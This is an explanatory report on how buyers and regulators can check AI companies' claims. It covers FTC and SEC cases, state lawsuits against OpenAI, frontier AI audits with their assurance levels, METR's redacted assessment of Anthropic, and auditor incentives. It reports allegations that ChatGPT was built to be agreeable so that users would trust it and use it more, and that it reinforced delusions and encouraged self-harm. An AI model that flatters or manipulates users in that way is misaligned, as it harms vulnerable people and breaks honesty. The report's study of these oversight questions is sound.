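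A missing audit also doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer may not use a tool that the law covers, and an applicant can't tell whether it does. This makes enforcement difficult. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints among the reasons. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), an online guide for employers, the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one.

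Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They also list limited proactive enforcement among the problems. Proactive enforcement matters here because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. The law produced a specific fairness claim that can be checked, but the public still can't tell which employers should be making one.

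### What regulators have punished

American regulators have had more success against companies that volunteered a precise claim and could not support it. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial recognition software for home security systems had no gender or racial bias. IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. The company settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

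A company breaks the law if it makes such a claim without evidence for it at the time, so the FTC did not have to measure the bias itself. Public tests can still strengthen a case. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* notes that results from NIST, the US standards agency, undermined IntelliVision's claims.

In April 2025 the FTC brought a similar case against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In independent testing on general text, it was 53 percent accurate, little better than chance. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado had claimed 98 percent accuracy for all types of AI-written text, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. Even a score of 98 percent on academic writing would not have supported a claim about all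 types of text. The final order requires Workado to have evidence for any such claim when it makes it, to keep that evidence, and to tell customers about the settlement.

In a 2026 case, buyers had almost no chance of discovering whether a service worked as advertised. Cox Media Group and two partners told small businesses that they could target advertisements using conversations overheard by smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data, according to the National Law Review. In August the FTC finalised orders requiring the three firms to pay a total of $930,000. Cox Media owes $880,000 of that, and the money will go to its customers, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000*.

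The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment firms, settled two comparable cases in March 2024. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty after telling clients that it used AI to invest based on their personal data, which it had not done. Global Predictions, which had advertised itself as the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000. The agency's enforcement chief is still looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

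On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts, alleging that it misled consumers about the safety of ChatGPT and failed to disclose known risks (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They say that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, and that the chatbot has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values.

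According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Any parent can check whether the controls exist. But parents would need a comparison with other chatbots to judge whether the protections lead the industry, and data on what happens to the children who use them to judge whether they work.

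The states have a harder task than the FTC had with Workado, because there is no agreed measure of "safe". A harmful conversation does not by itself show that OpenAI deceived anyone, since a company can honestly warn of a risk that later causes harm. The allegation about known risks looks more promising. If internal records showed that OpenAI had found a danger and told the public otherwise, a court could compare its public statements with those records.

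So far, regulators have succeeded mainly against specific claims about AI, such as an accuracy figure or the use of voice data, partly because agencies choose cases they expect to win. All the completed cases above ended in settlements, and none tested a leading developer's claim that its model was safe. Broad accusations can also be expensive for a company. The suits against OpenAI came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

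Even for specific claims, nobody has settled how much evidence is enough. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects companies to need information about both how a model was tested and how it was trained. The FTC has meanwhile proposed a policy that reaches well beyond advertising. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that developers could be guilty of deception under the policy if they alter a model's answers to comply with state laws without clearly saying so. Noble and Tsukayama object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that this would make the government an arbiter of truth. Their objection does not apply to an accuracy figure for a text detector, because a laboratory can test it.

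This pattern of enforcement gives developers a reason to be vague, because publishing a number risks a regulator testing it, while saying that they take safety seriously risks very little. A large customer can counter this by asking the developer to write the claim into the contract, with the test name, model version and score. A developer that refuses may have good reasons, but the customer should still give the claim less weight.

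## Using a third-party audit and checking the auditor

A customer who gets a test score written into a contract still has to trust that the developer ran the test properly. An outside auditor can check whether it did. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors get secure access to a developer's non-public information, use it to check the developer's safety and security claims, and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

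An audit is a credence good too, because its readers see the conclusion but not how hard the auditor looked. An auditor who searched for three months and found nothing can publish the same clean report as one who spent an afternoon reading the company's slides. The second auditor has undertreated the client, and people may never find out, since a model with a rare dangerous flaw can work normally for as long as it is on sale. Readers can still judge whether the auditor could have found a flaw.

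### What to look for in an audit report

1. What did the audit cover? A model can pass every test while its developer guards it badly against theft or uses a riskier version internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.
2. What could the auditor see? Tests of the public product support weaker conclusions than training records, staff interviews and access to unreleased models. It also matters who chose the tests, since a company can pick ones that it expects to pass.
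3. Who could edit the report? A company may have good reasons to correct errors and remove secrets. The report should say whether it removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on what is missing.
4. Who paid? Donations, free computing and job offers can influence an auditor as well as fees.
5. How long does the finding hold? Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or the software around it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. A report that gives no date or model version fails this test at once.

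### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides | The system had the stated properties, if the company's information was right | Yes, the best current practice |
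| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at company-wide risks | How well the company manages its risks, unless it hid something important | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | The same with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible | No |
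| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The company did not mislead the auditor about anything that matters | No |

The level measures the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so a developer could do badly in an AAL-2 audit. Nobody can yet carry out an audit that would rule out deception, so anyone who relies on an audit today is trusting the developer as well as the auditor.

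Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers whose models are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and two work for a company that insures AI risks, so some of their employers would gain from wider auditing. This is a reason to be careful with the recommendation, but the scale is useful even to readers who reject it.

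### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how to apply the five questions. In it, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines how much AI is speeding up research and development at Anthropic.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the evidence. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

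The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to broader abilities. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

METR had unusually deep access. For eleven weeks, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators inside the company, who held about 15 interviews with staff. They also saw training data that outsiders never see, including benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage from METR quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This looks like the access auditors would get in an AAL-2 audit, though such an audit would cover far more of the company.

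Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and listed what it could not describe, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the question.

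METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. An evaluator has little to evaluate without access to companies, so the need for access can influence it as payment would, though less obviously. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

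The finding describes October 2026, and METR published no forecasts for later models, so a reader in mid-2027 should not assume it describes the models of that time.

METR also examined Anthropic's earlier public statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Only someone with the private version could have known that the public sentence, though accurate, understated the acceleration.

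METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

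In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse. Outsiders can't watch an auditor work, but they can see whether it publishes findings unfavourable to its client.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system at 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

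The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent agency then repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The researchers could measure auditors' honesty by comparing the two sets of readings because both teams used the same technology and procedures, as UChicago Urban Labs explains.

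Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants responded by polluting less.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new pay, random assignment and repeat readings together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. Some of the improvement may also not carry over to AI. A second team can repeat a pollution reading and compare it with a legal limit, but two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model is safe. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants to share among its auditors. There are only a few leading AI developers and not many evaluators able to assess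 them, so random assignment could send a developer an auditor without the right skills. A repeat audit would also require the developer to share its secrets with a second team.

Central payment would be easier to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors. This would at least stop a developer from dropping an auditor it found too strict.

An auditor can have financial ties to AI developers even if it doesn't charge them fees. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, has never carried out a paid evaluation and took no money from AI companies in 2025. But according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 percent of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. These donations came without conditions, and Transluce bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating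 that developer's systems. Readers may still want to discount its findings about Anthropic a little, which they can do only because Transluce publishes these figures.

### Licensed verifiers, inspectors and insurers

Several lawmakers favour "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the government would license to certify developers. Supporters argue that these bodies understand the technology better than an agency would and can update their standards faster. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Verifiers competing for customers have a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat were.

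A government standard does not ensure honest audits. Gujarat had legal limits, and its auditors falsely reported that the plants met them. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that the government would still set the standard under a bipartisan bill, since a federal AI body would define acceptable risk, but auditors could misreport compliance there too.

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) likens licensed verifiers to the outside auditors of public companies' accounts. Those companies also pay their auditors, which makes the comparison less reassuring. After accounting scandals at Enron and other firms, the United States created a board in 2002 to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could check auditors' work,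 as the repeat readings did in Gujarat.

A body that checks the auditors would need the same scarce experts and secret information as they do, and the public could not see how thoroughly it worked either. But it would see many audits, so it could notice an auditor that never finds anything wrong.

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that the insurer assessing the risk loses money if it gets the risk wrong. Trout (2024) proposes a version for disasters, in which developers using more than a set amount of computing power would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. Insurance also helps when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns, at least up to the policy's limit.

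The main objection is that insurers can't see the risk either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers don't know which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never built a way to verify their customers' security. CSIS is describing customers that use AI, however, and the insurer of a large developer could insist on an audit before offering cover. The insurer would then have to judge the auditor. It would have its own money at stake, which is an improvement, but it would have no record of past AI disasters to use in setting a price.

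Insurers might also find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, leaves open whether insurers will spread good practice or merely shield their customers from liability.

### Why an honest certificate can still fail

Even if a competent and honest auditor certifies that one product is more reliable than its rival, the better product may still lose money, as Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) show in *AI as a Credence Good*. In their model, two AI companies compete, and each can sell a fast, cheap product or a reliable one that is slower and costs more to supply. A certificate correctly identifies the reliable product, but only some users understand it, and the rest choose by price and speed.

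Let *v* be what reliability is worth to a user, *c* the extra cost of supplying it, *d* the cost of the delay to the user, and *s* the share of users who understand the certificate. On average, users see the reliable product as better by *sv − d*. If reliability has no fixed cost and the certificate is free, a company that offers it against a cheap rival earns

(3*t* + *sv* − *d* − *c*)² / 18*t*

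where *t* measures how reluctant users are to switch companies. If both companies sell the cheap product, each earns *t*/2, which is what the formula gives when *sv − d − c* is zero. Reliability therefore pays only if *sv* is greater than *c + d*, or in other words if *s* is greater than (*c + d*)/*v*.

Illustrative numbers, not taken from the paper, show how demanding this is. Suppose reliability is worth 2 to a user, costs 0.5 more to supply and causes 0.3 in delay. Switching to the reliable product then raises a company's profit only if more than (0.5 + 0.3)/2, or 40 percent, of users understand the certificate. With *t* at 1, a company that sells the cheap product alongside a cheap rival earns 0.50. If it switches, it earns 0.44 when 30 percent of users understand the certificate and 0.64 when 60 percent do. Yet the reliable product produces a net gain of 1.2 per user, even for users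 who cannot read a certificate. Fixed costs or a charge for certification would make the switch less profitable.

Legal liability helps because it does not depend on what users understand. If selling the cheap product added 0.3 per user to a company's expected damages, reliability would in effect cost only 0.2 more, and the threshold would fall to 25 percent. A ban on unreliable products would also work, but it would take cheap tools away from people who use them for trivial tasks.

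Zhang, Li and Bao assume that users who don't understand a certificate ignore it. Real users can follow the advice of someone who does understand it, and a hospital can employ such a person, so the true threshold may be lower. Real certificates are also sometimes wrong, which makes them worth less than the ones in the model. Either way, an auditor who wants to change what people buy needs to publish a summary that buyers can follow and that states the scope, the level of assurance and the date.

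### Audit rules as of December 2026

Most American audit requirements are voluntary, not yet in force or not yet law. In September, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators, and says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

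Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so they may have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

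The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot programme under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. According to AI Frontiers, the verifiers' certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Zhang, Li and Bao recommend a similar arrangement, in which a certified provider faces less liability. Legal protection makes a certificate worth having even if few of a developer's customers understand it, but it also gives the developer a stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier.
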